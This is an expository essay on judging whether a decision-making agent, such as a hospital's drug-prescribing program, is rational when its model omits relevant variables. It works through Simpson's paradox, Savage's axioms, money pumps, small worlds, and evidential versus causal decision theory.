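# Judging whether an AI agent's decisions are rational when its model leaves out relevant variables

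## What does it mean for a decision model to leave out a relevant variable?

Decision theory studies how agents should choose when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. An agent can be a person, a hospital board, or a computer program that picks treatments without a human approving each one. It chooses using a model, a simplified picture of its situation that leaves out many features. These omissions usually do no harm, but sometimes the model lacks something that would have changed the choice. One observer may then call the agent irrational, while another replies that it reasoned well from what it had. Both can have a point, because "rational" covers several standards, and an agent with an incomplete model can meet some and fail others.

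Such observers judge the agent's decision procedure, the rule it uses to turn what it observes and believes into a choice. A single choice is poor evidence about the procedure, since its outcome can depend on luck.

### Expected utility

The best-known rule, to maximise expected utility, is defined in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is an option open to the agent. A state is a way the world might be, outside the agent's control, that helps determine what each act leads to. An outcome is what an act leads to in a given state. The statistician Leonard Savage set up decision problems this way in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and most later writers have followed him.

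In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) develops a version of decision theory for agents with limited time and knowledge. The first chapter, *Decision Problems*, gives the example of a traveller with an appointment who can walk and arrive a little late, or take a bus, which will arrive early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic.

| | Light traffic (probability 0.5) | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
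|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Walk | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers under the two states are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is by the traveller's own lights. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the products:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

The bus wins, 1.5 to 1. Had the traveller thought heavy traffic more than two-thirds likely, walking would have won.

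Everything in that table comes from the traveller's own view of the situation. If a burst water main has shut the road, the traveller will miss the appointment even though the arithmetic is correct. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that decision theorists often call their probabilities subjective without formally separating them from objective reality, and claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander therefore adds the agent's model to the description of the world as a variable, M. The expected utility of an act then has two values, one inside M and one in the actual population, and they can differ. Sjölander also proves that some decision theories do better than others. These proofs assume that each agent's model is correct in the respects its theory relies on, and omitted variables become a problem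 when that assumption fails.

### Two drugs

Suppose a hospital wants a program to choose between drugs A and B for a disease. Half of patients have a severe case and half a mild one. Recovery has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, so a drug's expected utility is the patient's chance of recovery with it. The first two columns below show the true recovery rates.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | If everyone took it | In the records |
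|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Drug B | 80% | 30% | 55% | 70% |

The program is not given these rates. It has the hospital's old records, which list each patient's drug and result but not severity. The doctors who treated these patients gave A to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and B to the rest.

Take 1,000 of those past patients, 500 of each kind. Drug A went to 400 severe cases, of whom 200 recovered, and to 100 mild cases, of whom 90 recovered. That makes 290 recoveries out of 500, or 58%. Drug B went to 100 severe cases, with 30 recoveries, and to 400 mild cases, with 320. That makes 350 out of 500, or 70%. (It is a coincidence that 70% is also the rate A would achieve if everyone took it.)

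An agent that treats these two rates as the next patient's chances of recovery will compute 0.58 for A and 0.70 for B, and prescribe B to everyone. Of the next 1,000 patients, 550 will recover, whereas 700 would have recovered on A. The agent also does worse than the doctors whose records it learned from, who prescribed both treatments and saw 640 of every 1,000 patients recover.

The 70% for B describes a group in which four out of five patients had mild cases, and the agent's future patients will not look like that. Statisticians distinguish conditioning on an action, which means looking at how things went in the cases where someone took it, from intervening, which means working out how things would go if someone imposed it. The agent's mistake was to use a figure obtained by conditioning to predict the result of an intervention. Evidential decision theory values acts by conditioning, and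 causal decision theory values them by intervening.

This kind of reversal, where one option does better in every group but worse overall, is called Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, describe a well-known case that Charig and colleagues first reported in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986). Surgeons removed kidney stones either by open surgery or through a puncture in the skin. Open surgery succeeded more often with small stones (81 of 87 patients, against 234 of 270 for the puncture) and with large ones (192 of 263, against 55 of 80), but less often overall (78.0% against 82.6%). About three-quarters of the patients with large stones had open surgery, while about three-quarters of those with small stones had the puncture, so the totals are no guide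 to which treatment works better. The results within each group don't prove that open surgery is better either, since nobody assigned the patients at random and they may have differed in more than stone size.

The hospital's records could plausibly lack severity. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* (Ajabnoor, 2026), a review of research methods for studying drugs in large populations, lists disease severity among the variables that routine health data often lack or measure badly. Epidemiologists call it confounding by indication when the reason for prescribing a drug, such as how ill the patient is, also affects the result.

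### Two senses of "relevant"

*Decision Problems* counts a feature as relevant if the choice of action is sensitive to the values one might reasonably assign to it. Whether to take an umbrella is sensitive to the probability of rain but quite insensitive to the probability of a dust storm on Mars. By this test, severity is not relevant to the choice between A and B. Drug A is better by 10 points in mild cases and by 20 in severe ones, so it is the better choice whatever the mix of patients. A doctor who knew the four true rates could prescribe A without checking how severe a patient's case was.

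The agent, however, has to learn the rates, and it needs the severity column to learn them from these records. It could use that column to split the patients into two groups and read off 90, 80, 50 and 30. If the column is missing, the agent gets even the ranking of the drugs backwards.

A variable can be relevant because it would change the best choice, or because it would change what the agent should infer from its data. Severity is relevant only in the second way. An engineer who kept only the variables that would change the action if known would remove severity, and without it the agent could not interpret its data correctly. In what follows, a relevant variable is one that is relevant in either way, and an omitted variable is a relevant variable that the agent's model does not represent.

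Whether the agent needs to know about severity to learn which drug is better depends on how the records came about. If the doctors had tossed a coin for each patient, the records would have shown roughly 70% for A and 55% for B, and the agent would have chosen correctly without knowing that severe cases exist. The figures in the actual records can't settle which drug is better, because they could be the same if the missing variable were something the drug affects, such as the patient's blood pressure a week later. In that case the totals would be the right guide (assuming the patients given A and those given B didn't differ in other ways), and B would be the better drug, because moving patients into the bad group is part of A's effect. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) treats the paradox as a problem about decisions for this reason. Its main result is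 that, in the simplest case, with two-valued variables and a two-valued common cause behind treatment and outcome, the agent should compare the treatments within each group instead of using the totals.

Omitting a variable often makes a model misspecified, but the two aren't the same. A model usually has adjustable settings, and it is misspecified if no setting matches how the world works. The agent's model has one setting per drug, a recovery rate assumed to be the same for past and future patients. Drug A's true recovery rate is 58% in the old records and 70% when everyone takes it, so no single value can match both. If the records came from a trial that assigned drugs by coin toss, the same model would be correct even though it still omits severity. A model can also include every relevant variable and still be misspecified, for instance by using a straight line where the real relation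 is curved.

### Four things a model can lack

Most of the variables that any model leaves out only add noise. Patients differ in sleep, diet and many other things that affect recovery, but these differences average out over enough patients as long as they don't also affect who gets which drug. Sjölander represents this mathematically by giving each variable an error term, which combines all the causes the model doesn't list, and requiring the error terms of different variables to be statistically independent. An unlisted cause shared by two variables would make their error terms dependent, so the modeller has to include it in the model as a separate variable.

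A formula in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) makes the same point with weights. A drug's overall recovery rate is the average of its rates in the separate groups, each weighted by that group's share among the people who took the drug:

- Drug A: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%
- Drug B: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

If severity has no bearing on who gets which drug, both drugs have the same weights, and a reversal is mathematically impossible. So a variable isn't dangerous to leave out just because it has a large effect on the outcome. Severity changes the chance of recovery by 40 or 50 percentage points, but if a coin toss decided who got which drug, it would still be noise rather than an omitted variable in the sense above.

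In the actual records, severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both which action someone takes and how things turn out. More records of the same kind would make the 58% and 70% figures more precise but would not remove the confounding. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call this an identification problem, one that does not shrink as the sample grows. They describe the missing data as the results each patient would have had on the other drug. An analyst who assumes that those results resemble the observed ones gets a single figure for each drug. To Dominitz and Manski's knowledge, machine learning methods mostly rely on this assumption, as the agent in the example does.

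An analyst can also make no assumptions and calculate a range for each drug's recovery rate. Half of the past patients took A and 58% of them recovered, so 29% of all patients are known to recover on A. Anywhere from none to all of the half who took B might have recovered on A, so the recovery rate if everyone took A is between 29% and 79%. The same reasoning gives a range of 35% to 85% for B. The true rates, 70% for A and 55% for B, are within these ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that the analyst can't tell from the records alone which drug is better.

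The agent may know that some cases are severe but have no column for severity. A different problem arises when a possibility has never been considered. Suppose that a common painkiller blocks drug A and that nobody, including the programmers, has thought of this. The agent can't assign the possibility any probability, even a low one, because its table has no state for it. As Dominitz and Manski point out, the theory requires the decision maker to list the possible states before choosing, so it deals in known unknowns. An option is dominated if some other option does at least as well in every listed state and better in at least one. An agent whose list is too short can therefore reject an option as dominated when that option is the best one in a state missing from the list.

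An agent that discovers a missing variable later can only partly make up for having left it out. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) describes a learning agent whose initial set of variables is incomplete rather than wrong, and which adds variables as it learns. When the agent discovers a new chance variable, the values that variable took in earlier rounds remain permanently hidden from it. Bradley thinks standard expected utility theory is essentially correct for agents who are aware of every relevant possibility and can judge its probability and worth. He considers it inapplicable, rather than false, for all other agents.

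A decision model can also leave out something that affects how much an outcome is worth to the agent. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma compares living on a boat for a year with staying at home. The boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and staying at home has a utility of 100. If the boat is equally likely to be seaworthy or not, its expected utility is 110, so it is the better choice. Thoma then calls this decision table "hopelessly underspecified", because the value of a year on a seaworthy boat also depends on whether the agent has enough money. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's rule that an outcome needs a more detailed description if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without that circumstance.

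Suppose drug A has a harm of this kind, a lasting tremor that patients would consider as bad as a 15-point loss in their chance of recovery. For mild cases A is then worth 0.75 against B's 0.80, and for severe cases 0.35 against 0.30. The best policy is now to give B to mild cases and A to severe ones, which is roughly what the old doctors did. Severity made no difference to the choice when only recovery counted, but now it determines which drug is better, and no amount of data on recovery would reveal that.

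Leaving an agent's goal out of a model can also mislead observers. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives a procedure for identifying a system's decision and goal variables from its causal structure. If the real goal is not among the variables, the procedure labels the goal's direct causes as goals instead. An analyst with no variable for a patient's overall wellbeing could therefore conclude that the old doctors cared about recovery for its own sake.

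### Four standards for one agent

Back to the example as first set up, without tremors or painkillers. The agent trusted the pooled records and prescribed B. An outsider could judge its procedure by at least four standards:

- Coherence: do the agent's beliefs and preferences fit with one another?
- Good results: does the procedure lead to good outcomes in the world as it is?
- Support by the evidence: do the agent's data justify the beliefs on which it acts?
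- Best use of limited means: could an agent with the same time, data and computing power have done better?

The agent's choice is coherent. It prefers recovery and believes that B offers a 70% chance of it and A a 58% chance, so it picks B. Given those beliefs, choosing A would have been inconsistent. Bradley requires only this consistency for rationality as such, and expressly declines to tell agents what their decision problem really is. It is open to dispute whether consistency within a simplified problem, which Savage called a small world, should count for so much.

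Sjölander proposes scoring a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker imposed it on a whole population. The same method works for cruder procedures. By this measure, trusting the pooled records fails: it scores 0.55, lower than the 0.70 for prescribing whichever drug comes first in the alphabet. Yet few people would call the alphabetical rule the more rational way to practise medicine.

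The agent also fails the evidence standard, but for another reason. The records support only a range of 29% to 79% for A and 35% to 85% for B, yet the agent acted on two exact figures. An agent that acknowledged the ranges and then chose B because it had nothing better to go on would meet this standard and cure just as few people. If the hospital had given the agent good reason to believe that the old doctors assigned the drugs at random, its two figures would have been well supported but still wrong.

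We can't apply the standard of limited means until we know what the agent's means were. If the agent could have learned each patient's severity by phoning the ward, it missed an easy opportunity. If it would have to run a test to learn each extra variable, ignoring some relevant ones may be sensible. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (2020) offers a conjecture that, if true, would lead us to expect rational agents to ignore relevant variables quite often.

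It also matters whether the agent decides once or repeatedly. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) studies agents that decide repeatedly and cannot work out every consequence of what they know. Roughly, it requires such an agent to keep testing hypotheses about which choices bring high rewards, and to follow the ones whose predictions hold up. The old records put drug B's recovery rate at 70%, but only 55% of new patients recover on it. If the agent keeps adding new results to the old records, B's average falls to A's 58% after about 2,000 more patients. The agent then switches to A and finds that it works far better than the records suggested. About 300 more of those patients would have recovered on A.

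## Is an agent rational if its choices are consistent within its own simplified model?

Of the four standards, the hospital's agent met coherence most easily. Economists take this standard very seriously. In the Bayesian approach, an agent assigns a probability to everything it is unsure of, revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and maximises expected utility. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* describes this approach as the only serious candidate for a standard of rationality in economic theory, probably because Savage and others derived expected utility from axioms. If rationality requires only that an agent satisfy the axioms, then the agent that prescribes B is rational, and the missing severity column is just bad luck.

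### What the axioms require

Savage's axioms are conditions on an agent's preferences between acts. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, explains all seven. In plain words:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and if it prefers f to g and g to h, it prefers f to h.
- If two acts have the same result in some event, the agent ignores that event when comparing them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. If two treatment plans differ only in what they prescribe for severe cases, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what both prescribe for mild ones.
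- Replacing a result with a better one, in any event the agent thinks possible, improves the act. How the agent ranks results doesn't depend on the state in which they occur.
- The agent's bets reveal stable beliefs. If it would rather win $10 on rain than on snow, it would also rather win a car on rain than on snow.
- The agent isn't indifferent between all results.
- The last two axioms are technical. One requires states so finely divisible that changing the result in any one small piece never reverses a preference, and the other extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible results.

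Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all seven, there is exactly one probability distribution P over the states, together with a utility function U, such that the agent weakly prefers f to g exactly when

Σ P(s) × U(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × U(g(s))

(With infinitely many states, the sums become integrals.) The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem. It means that the agent chooses as if it calculated expected utilities, whether or not it actually does.

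None of the axioms requires an agent's beliefs to fit the evidence. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, imagines a roulette player who feels lucky and bets consistently, using probabilities that differ from the wheel's. This player can satisfy the axioms just as well as someone who bets by the true odds.

### How incoherence can cost money

The usual reason for caring about coherence is that incoherent agents will pay for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells the story of an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each gives more prestige for slightly less money, but prefers assistant to full because it pays a lot more. The academic starts with the full professorship, and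 the dean charges $20 for each change:

1. The academic pays $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship.
2. The academic pays $20 to swap the assistant professorship for the associate professorship.
3. The academic pays $20 to swap the associate professorship for the full professorship.

The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

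Gustafsson finds this simple version unconvincing because someone who foresaw all three offers could stop after the first. The academic would see that taking the second offer would lead to taking the third, and so back to the full professorship with less money, which is worse than keeping the assistant professorship. More elaborate versions work even on agents with foresight. Gustafsson uses them to defend three of the four basic axioms of a related version of expected utility theory, and comes close for the fourth. A parallel argument, the Dutch book, applies to beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks a patient is 60% likely to recover and also 60% likely not to. It will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the patient recovers, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the patient doesn't. It then spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever happens.

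In both arguments, the exploiter needs no special knowledge. Gustafsson insists that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

### Betting against the hospital's agent

The agent that prescribes B can extend its two figures, 70% for B and 58% for A, to a full probability distribution. If it maximises expected utility under that distribution, it satisfies every axiom. It can't be used as a money pump either. If a recovery is worth $1 to it, it will pay up to 12 cents to swap a course of A for a course of B, but it won't pay anything to swap back.

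Someone who knows more than the agent can still make money from it. Suppose the agent will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a bet that pays $1 if a patient on B recovers. An insider who can see how ill each patient is will sell the agent the bet on severely ill patients, 30% of whom recover, and buy it on mildly ill patients, 80% of whom recover. The insider gains an average of 40 cents per severe case and 10 cents per mild case. Over 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, that comes to about $250 if the agent doesn't revise its 70% estimate. Someone who couldn't tell the patients apart but knew the true overall recovery rate of 55% could sell the bet on every patient and make about $150.

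However, the insider can lose on any of these bets. When a severe patient recovers, the insider has collected 70 cents and must pay $1. The insider also can't combine bets into a package that is certain to win, because a package that lost the agent money in every state would have a negative expected value by the agent's own probabilities, and the agent would turn it down. So checking for sure losses won't reveal the missing variable. The agent loses money only on average, to people with better information, and by Gustafsson's condition such losses don't show that it is irrational.

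A second agent has the severity column and knows the four true recovery rates, but still prescribes B to everyone. It believes that A is better for both mild and severe cases. Severity counts as a state in Savage's sense because the drug can't change how ill the patient already was, so the sure-thing principle requires the agent to prefer A for a patient whose severity it doesn't know. It prefers B, so it is incoherent. Both agents give every patient the same drug and cure the same number, but only the one with more knowledge violates an axiom. If coherence were sufficient for rationality, an engineer could make the second agent rational by deleting the severity column from its data.

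This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge agents by coherence alone.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage did not claim that his theory applies to every decision. He thought that in principle a person has only one decision to make, how to live, and that a model of that decision would cover everything that could ever matter to them. He called what such a model describes the grand world. In practice people isolate a simpler problem, a small world, and Savage admitted it was "difficult to say with any completeness how such isolated situations are actually arrived at". *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園, 2000) reprints the passage in English with Japanese commentary.

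In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. On the simplest analysis, he chooses between three certain enjoyments. But a convertible is fragile, and only worth having if he gets the long holiday somewhere warm that he hopes for. If someone in his family falls ill, he will need the cash, and if inflation is high, he will be glad he spent it. The results of owning the convertible therefore depend on the state of the grand world. Savage defines an act as something with different results in different states, so, in his words, "a small-world consequence is a grand-world act".

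Building a small world means grouping the states of the grand world into coarser ones and choosing some grand-world acts to serve as consequences. Savage called the result a microcosm if it satisfies the axioms, each small-world event has the same probability as in the grand world, and the utility of each small-world consequence equals its expected utility in the grand world. Drechsler reports that the utilities always agree if the axioms hold, but that the probabilities may not. Savage called a small world that satisfies the axioms but has different probabilities a pseudo-microcosm.

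Suppose, for example, that Jones thinks fuel is equally likely to be cheap or expensive next year, and that any car is worth twice as much to him if fuel is cheap.

| | Cheap fuel (probability 0.5) | Expensive fuel (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Sedan | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| No car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One ticket wins Jones the convertible if fuel is cheap, and another wins it if fuel is expensive. The first is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to him and the second 0.5 × 4 = 2. An analyst who treats the convertible as a prize with one fixed value will conclude that Jones thinks cheap fuel is twice as likely as expensive fuel, with a probability of 2/3. Tickets for the sedan are worth 3 and 1.5, which gives 2/3 again. The analyst's utilities are also correct, since 2/3 × 6 = 4. Jones's choices among these tickets are consistent, but the probability inferred from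 them is wrong, because he actually thinks cheap fuel has a probability of 1/2. (Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states, but the analyst could supply them by making the tickets depend on coin tosses as well.) The error would show only if someone offered Jones a prize, perhaps cash, whose value to him didn't vary with the price of fuel.

The grand-world probabilities in Savage's definition are also the person's own, so even a true microcosm only reproduces what the agent would believe if it considered everything, and those beliefs could be false. Drechsler, following the statistician Glenn Shafer, notes that no one can check whether a small world is a microcosm. Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction". In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) proposes treating an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game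 of chance and can be good or bad. The hospital's agent in effect compares giving a patient drug B to drawing from an urn in which 70 of every 100 balls win. Its arithmetic is right for the urn, but the analogy is bad because the next patient isn't a draw from the urn that produced the records.

### Does Jeffrey's theory avoid the problem?

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey drops Savage's division into acts, states and consequences. An agent in Jeffrey's theory has probabilities and utilities for propositions of every kind, including propositions about what it will do. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay that compares the two theories, illustrates Jeffrey's main axiom with museums. If you prefer one museum to another, then the prospect of visiting one or the other must be worse than certainly visiting your favourite and better than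 certainly visiting the other. For two propositions X and Y that can't both be true, a comment on the essay gives the exact rule:

U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The value of an option therefore does not depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Jones can value the convertible at 6, or at 8 with cheap fuel and 4 with expensive fuel, which average to 6. He does not have to treat owning a convertible as a certain enjoyment. Unlike Savage's theory, this one also does not require the agent to rank every imaginable pairing of states with results, such as an act that brings nuclear war if it rains.

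Suppose the agent in the drug example learns about severity but expects the drugs to be prescribed to its own patients in the same pattern as before. The rule then averages each drug's rates for mild and severe cases, using the weights from the records, and again gives values of 0.58 for A and 0.70 for B. The coarse and fine models agree, as the theory predicts, but both favour B, the worse drug.

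Jeffrey's theory removes one kind of conflict between small and large models, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should expect the old pattern among its own patients, which depends on the difference between conditioning and intervening. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that one can also state a causal decision rule within Jeffrey's framework. The theory covers only propositions that the agent can entertain, so it doesn't help an agent that has never thought of severity.

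### When a small world is good enough

Since every usable model is a small world, it would help to know which ones are safe. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when someone who overlooks certain propositions will still choose what a fully aware person would. They give two conditions that are jointly sufficient. First, total utility must have the form

U = V + W + kVW

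where V depends only on the events and choices the person has considered, W depends only on those they have overlooked, and k is a constant (such that 1 + kV and 1 + kW are always positive). Secondly, the considered events must be statistically independent of the overlooked ones.

The proof has two cases. If k isn't zero, the formula is equivalent to 1 + kU = (1 + kV)(1 + kW). With independence, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, so the overlooked part multiplies every option by the same positive number, which can't change their order. If k is zero, the two parts add up, and the result holds without independence.

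One case that fits is a person whose willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich she already is. Suppose she is deciding whether to insure her house in Houston against floods, and has forgotten that an uncle may leave her some money. If the legacy has nothing to do with the weather, forgetting it does no harm. But if she has also overlooked that the hurricane that would flood her house would put her employer out of business, she will undervalue the insurance, because the risk to her job is not independent of the risk to her house.

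In the variation on the hospital example, the lasting tremor from drug A violates the first condition. This overlooked harm depends on which drug the agent gives, so it can't go into W.

Leaving out severity makes the small world inadequate even when only recovery counts. In that case the agent has overlooked nothing of value, so W and k are both zero and the conditions are met. But Grant and Quiggin also assume that the less aware person has the probabilities that a fully aware one would reach by averaging over whatever the other overlooks. A fully aware agent would put recovery on B at 55%, and this one puts it at 70%. The conditions deal with variables that would change the choice if known. They presuppose that the agent has already drawn the right conclusions from its data, which this agent did not do because the severity column was missing.

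In practice, an agent can't check conditions about propositions it has never considered, though someone with a larger model could check them for it.

### Can the agent just use a bigger model?

Binmore concludes that Bayesian decision theory is right only in small worlds, and compares people who apply it everywhere to flat-earthers. Euclid's geometry works for triangles in a field, but the angles of a very large triangle on the earth's surface add up to more than 180 degrees. Binmore reports that Savage himself called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory where people can't foresee the possible consequences of their choices before acting. Binmore mainly objects that the axioms ensure consistency but not accuracy. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, despite knowing that they are inconsistent where they overlap, because each predicts so well in its own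 domain.

On Binmore's reading of Savage's theory, the agent does most of its reasoning before the axioms apply. It imagines each possible course of events, asks what it would believe after each one, and adjusts its answers until they are consistent. Savage did something like this with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Together these choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in an 89% chance of an outcome that both options share, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. When Savage learned that his own answers were inconsistent, he changed one and said he had corrected an error.

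The hospital's programmers could also have asked what they would believe if they learned that B had gone mostly to mild cases. They would have answered that 70% was too high. They would then have had to ask how likely it was that B had gone mostly to mild cases, and they might have looked for the severity data. But an observer who checks the finished agent against the axioms can't tell whether anyone asked these questions, and outside a small world nobody can work through every such question in advance. Binmore thinks an agent may reasonably rethink its beliefs from scratch, instead of updating them by rule, when something happens that it had never considered. He doesn't object to using the theory in games, where the rules fix the possibilities, or in statistics when similar starting probabilities have worked well before.

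A Bayesian can reply that the theory is sound and the model needs to be bigger. If severity matters, the model should include it. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recalls the statistician Dennis Lindley's argument that, because Bayesian probability rests on axioms, its critics must say which axiom they reject.

The reply is fair but incomplete. Adding severity is the right thing to do in the hospital, but a critic can accept all seven axioms and still object to the agent, because the axioms start from a list of states and none of them determines what must be on it. Binmore adds that even in small worlds we seldom know the correct list. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) discusses models that address this by leaving the learning procedure open to new concepts, so the agent doesn't need a complete list at the start.

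Adding severity to the hospital agent's list of possibilities wouldn't be enough if the programmers still had no data on it. The agent would also need a belief about which patients received which drug. If it believed that the doctors ignored severity, it would go on prescribing B. If it believed that they kept A mainly for severe cases, and that severity matters as much as it really does, it would switch to A. Both beliefs are coherent, so the agent would need to know something about how doctors prescribe to choose between them.

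## What happens when the missing variable influences both the choice and the result?

An agent's belief about how the doctors chose their drugs is a belief about causes, and the two main decision theories differ on how causes should affect a choice. Under evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by what the act would indicate, while under causal decision theory it evaluates the act by what it would bring about. One might hope to fix the hospital's agent by giving it the right theory.

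### Two ways to value an act

Both theories require an agent to maximise expected utility, but they weight the possibilities differently. Let s be the features the act can't change, such as how ill a patient already is, and let U(a, s) be the expected utility of act a when s holds.

- Evidential decision theory: choose the act with the highest Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)
- Causal decision theory: choose the act with the highest Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

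The first sum is the expected utility conditional on the act, E(U | a). The second is the expected utility if someone imposed the act, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as E(U | do(a)). The two expressions for causal decision theory agree only if s includes every common cause of the act and the result.

Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, explain the difference with causal diagrams. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first may change the second. In the hospital, arrows run from severity to both the choice of drug and recovery, and from the drug to recovery. To work out the effect of imposing a drug, we delete every arrow that points to the choice of drug, set the choice ourselves, and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. Pearl calls this graph surgery. Governments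 sometimes do this in practice. For example, a draft lottery sends people into the army whatever their background, which removes the arrow from background to military service, so economists can use it to estimate how serving affects people.

Given the full diagram, the evidential formula gives B a value of 70%, its rate in the old records, while the causal formula gives it 55%, the rate it would achieve if everyone took it.

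### The smoking lesion

Philosophers often compare the theories using an imaginary medical case in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. In many versions, smoking itself does no harm. Sjölander points out that statisticians would call this a standard example of confounding. The lesion has arrows to smoking and to cancer, just as severity has arrows to the drug and to recovery.

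Suppose half the population has the lesion. Of these people, 80% smoke and 30% get cancer. Of the rest, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Smoking adds 5 units of utility for anyone, and cancer subtracts 100. Four out of five smokers then have the lesion, so the cancer rate among smokers is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

| | Cancer rate among people who do this | Evidential value | Cancer rate if everyone did this | Causal value |
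|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 25% | −20 | 17.5% | −12.5 |
| Abstain | 10% | −10 | 17.5% | −17.5 |

The causal agent smokes, while the evidential agent abstains and gives up 5 units. Abstaining doesn't protect it, because it either already has the lesion or doesn't. Sjölander considers this case relatively uncontroversial, unlike Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly.

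The evidential agent's use of these statistics is also odd because they may not apply to someone who deliberates carefully. Sjölander notes that if everyone followed one of these two theories, each person's choice would depend only on their theory and their model of the world. The lesion would then have no effect on who smokes, unless it altered people's theories or models. So the correlation in the table must come from people who choose in some other way, perhaps by giving in to a craving.

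### The tickle defence

Defenders of evidential decision theory have an answer that starts from the craving. Suppose the lesion leads to smoking only by causing a craving, which seven in eight carriers feel and only one in eight other people. People with the craving smoke nine times out of ten, and people without it smoke one time in ten. (These figures reproduce the smoking rates of 80% and 20%.) The argument then runs as follows:

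1. Before choosing, the agent notices that she has the craving, or "tickle".
2. She concludes that she probably has the lesion, with a probability of 7/8. Her chance of cancer is now about 27%.
3. Among people with the craving, smokers and abstainers carry the lesion equally often, because the lesion has no other way of affecting the choice. Smoking would therefore tell her nothing more about the lesion.
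4. Her chance of cancer is 27% whether she smokes or not, so smoking is better by 5 units.

If she notices that she has no craving, her chance of cancer is about 8% whether or not she smokes, so the expected utility of smoking is again higher by 5. Evidential and causal decision theory now recommend the same choice.

A hidden cause does not always produce a craving that the agent can notice. The philosopher Ellery Eells therefore proposed that the agent's own deliberation could provide evidence about the cause. *Metatickles and ratificationism* (1986) describes one version of the argument. The agent calculates how desirable each act is and tentatively inclines towards one. She then recalculates in light of that inclination, adjusts it, and repeats the process. By the time she acts, she has learned whatever she could from her inclination. Eells required that she monitor the relevant aspects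 of her deliberation and know, for instance, what her beliefs and desires are.

The defence works only if the agent's model of herself includes every route by which the hidden cause reaches her choice. Suppose she has the craving, and it pulls her towards smoking, but her self-model has no variable for it. Then she can't take the first step. She can only compare the 25% for smokers with the 10% for abstainers, so she abstains. Noticing the craving may not be enough either. If the lesion also weakens people's resolve at the last moment, after they have taken stock of their inclinations, the final act still gives some evidence about the lesion. In both cases, the agent's self-model omits a relevant variable.

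The hospital's agent could pass this test and still go wrong. Its choices depend on its code and its records, and it never sees how ill a patient is. If it understood this, it wouldn't take its own prescription of B as a sign that the patient had a mild case. It would expect half its patients to have severe cases whichever drug it chose. But to estimate B's value, it would need separate recovery rates for mild and severe cases treated with B, and its records don't contain these because they don't include severity.

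### The right theory with the wrong diagram

Now suppose the agent uses causal decision theory, and its diagram contains only drug, recovery, and an arrow from the first to the second. To find the effect of imposing B, it deletes any arrows that point to the choice of drug. There are none, so imposing B is equivalent to observing B in this diagram. The agent computes 58% for A and 70% for B, as the evidential agent did, and prescribes B.

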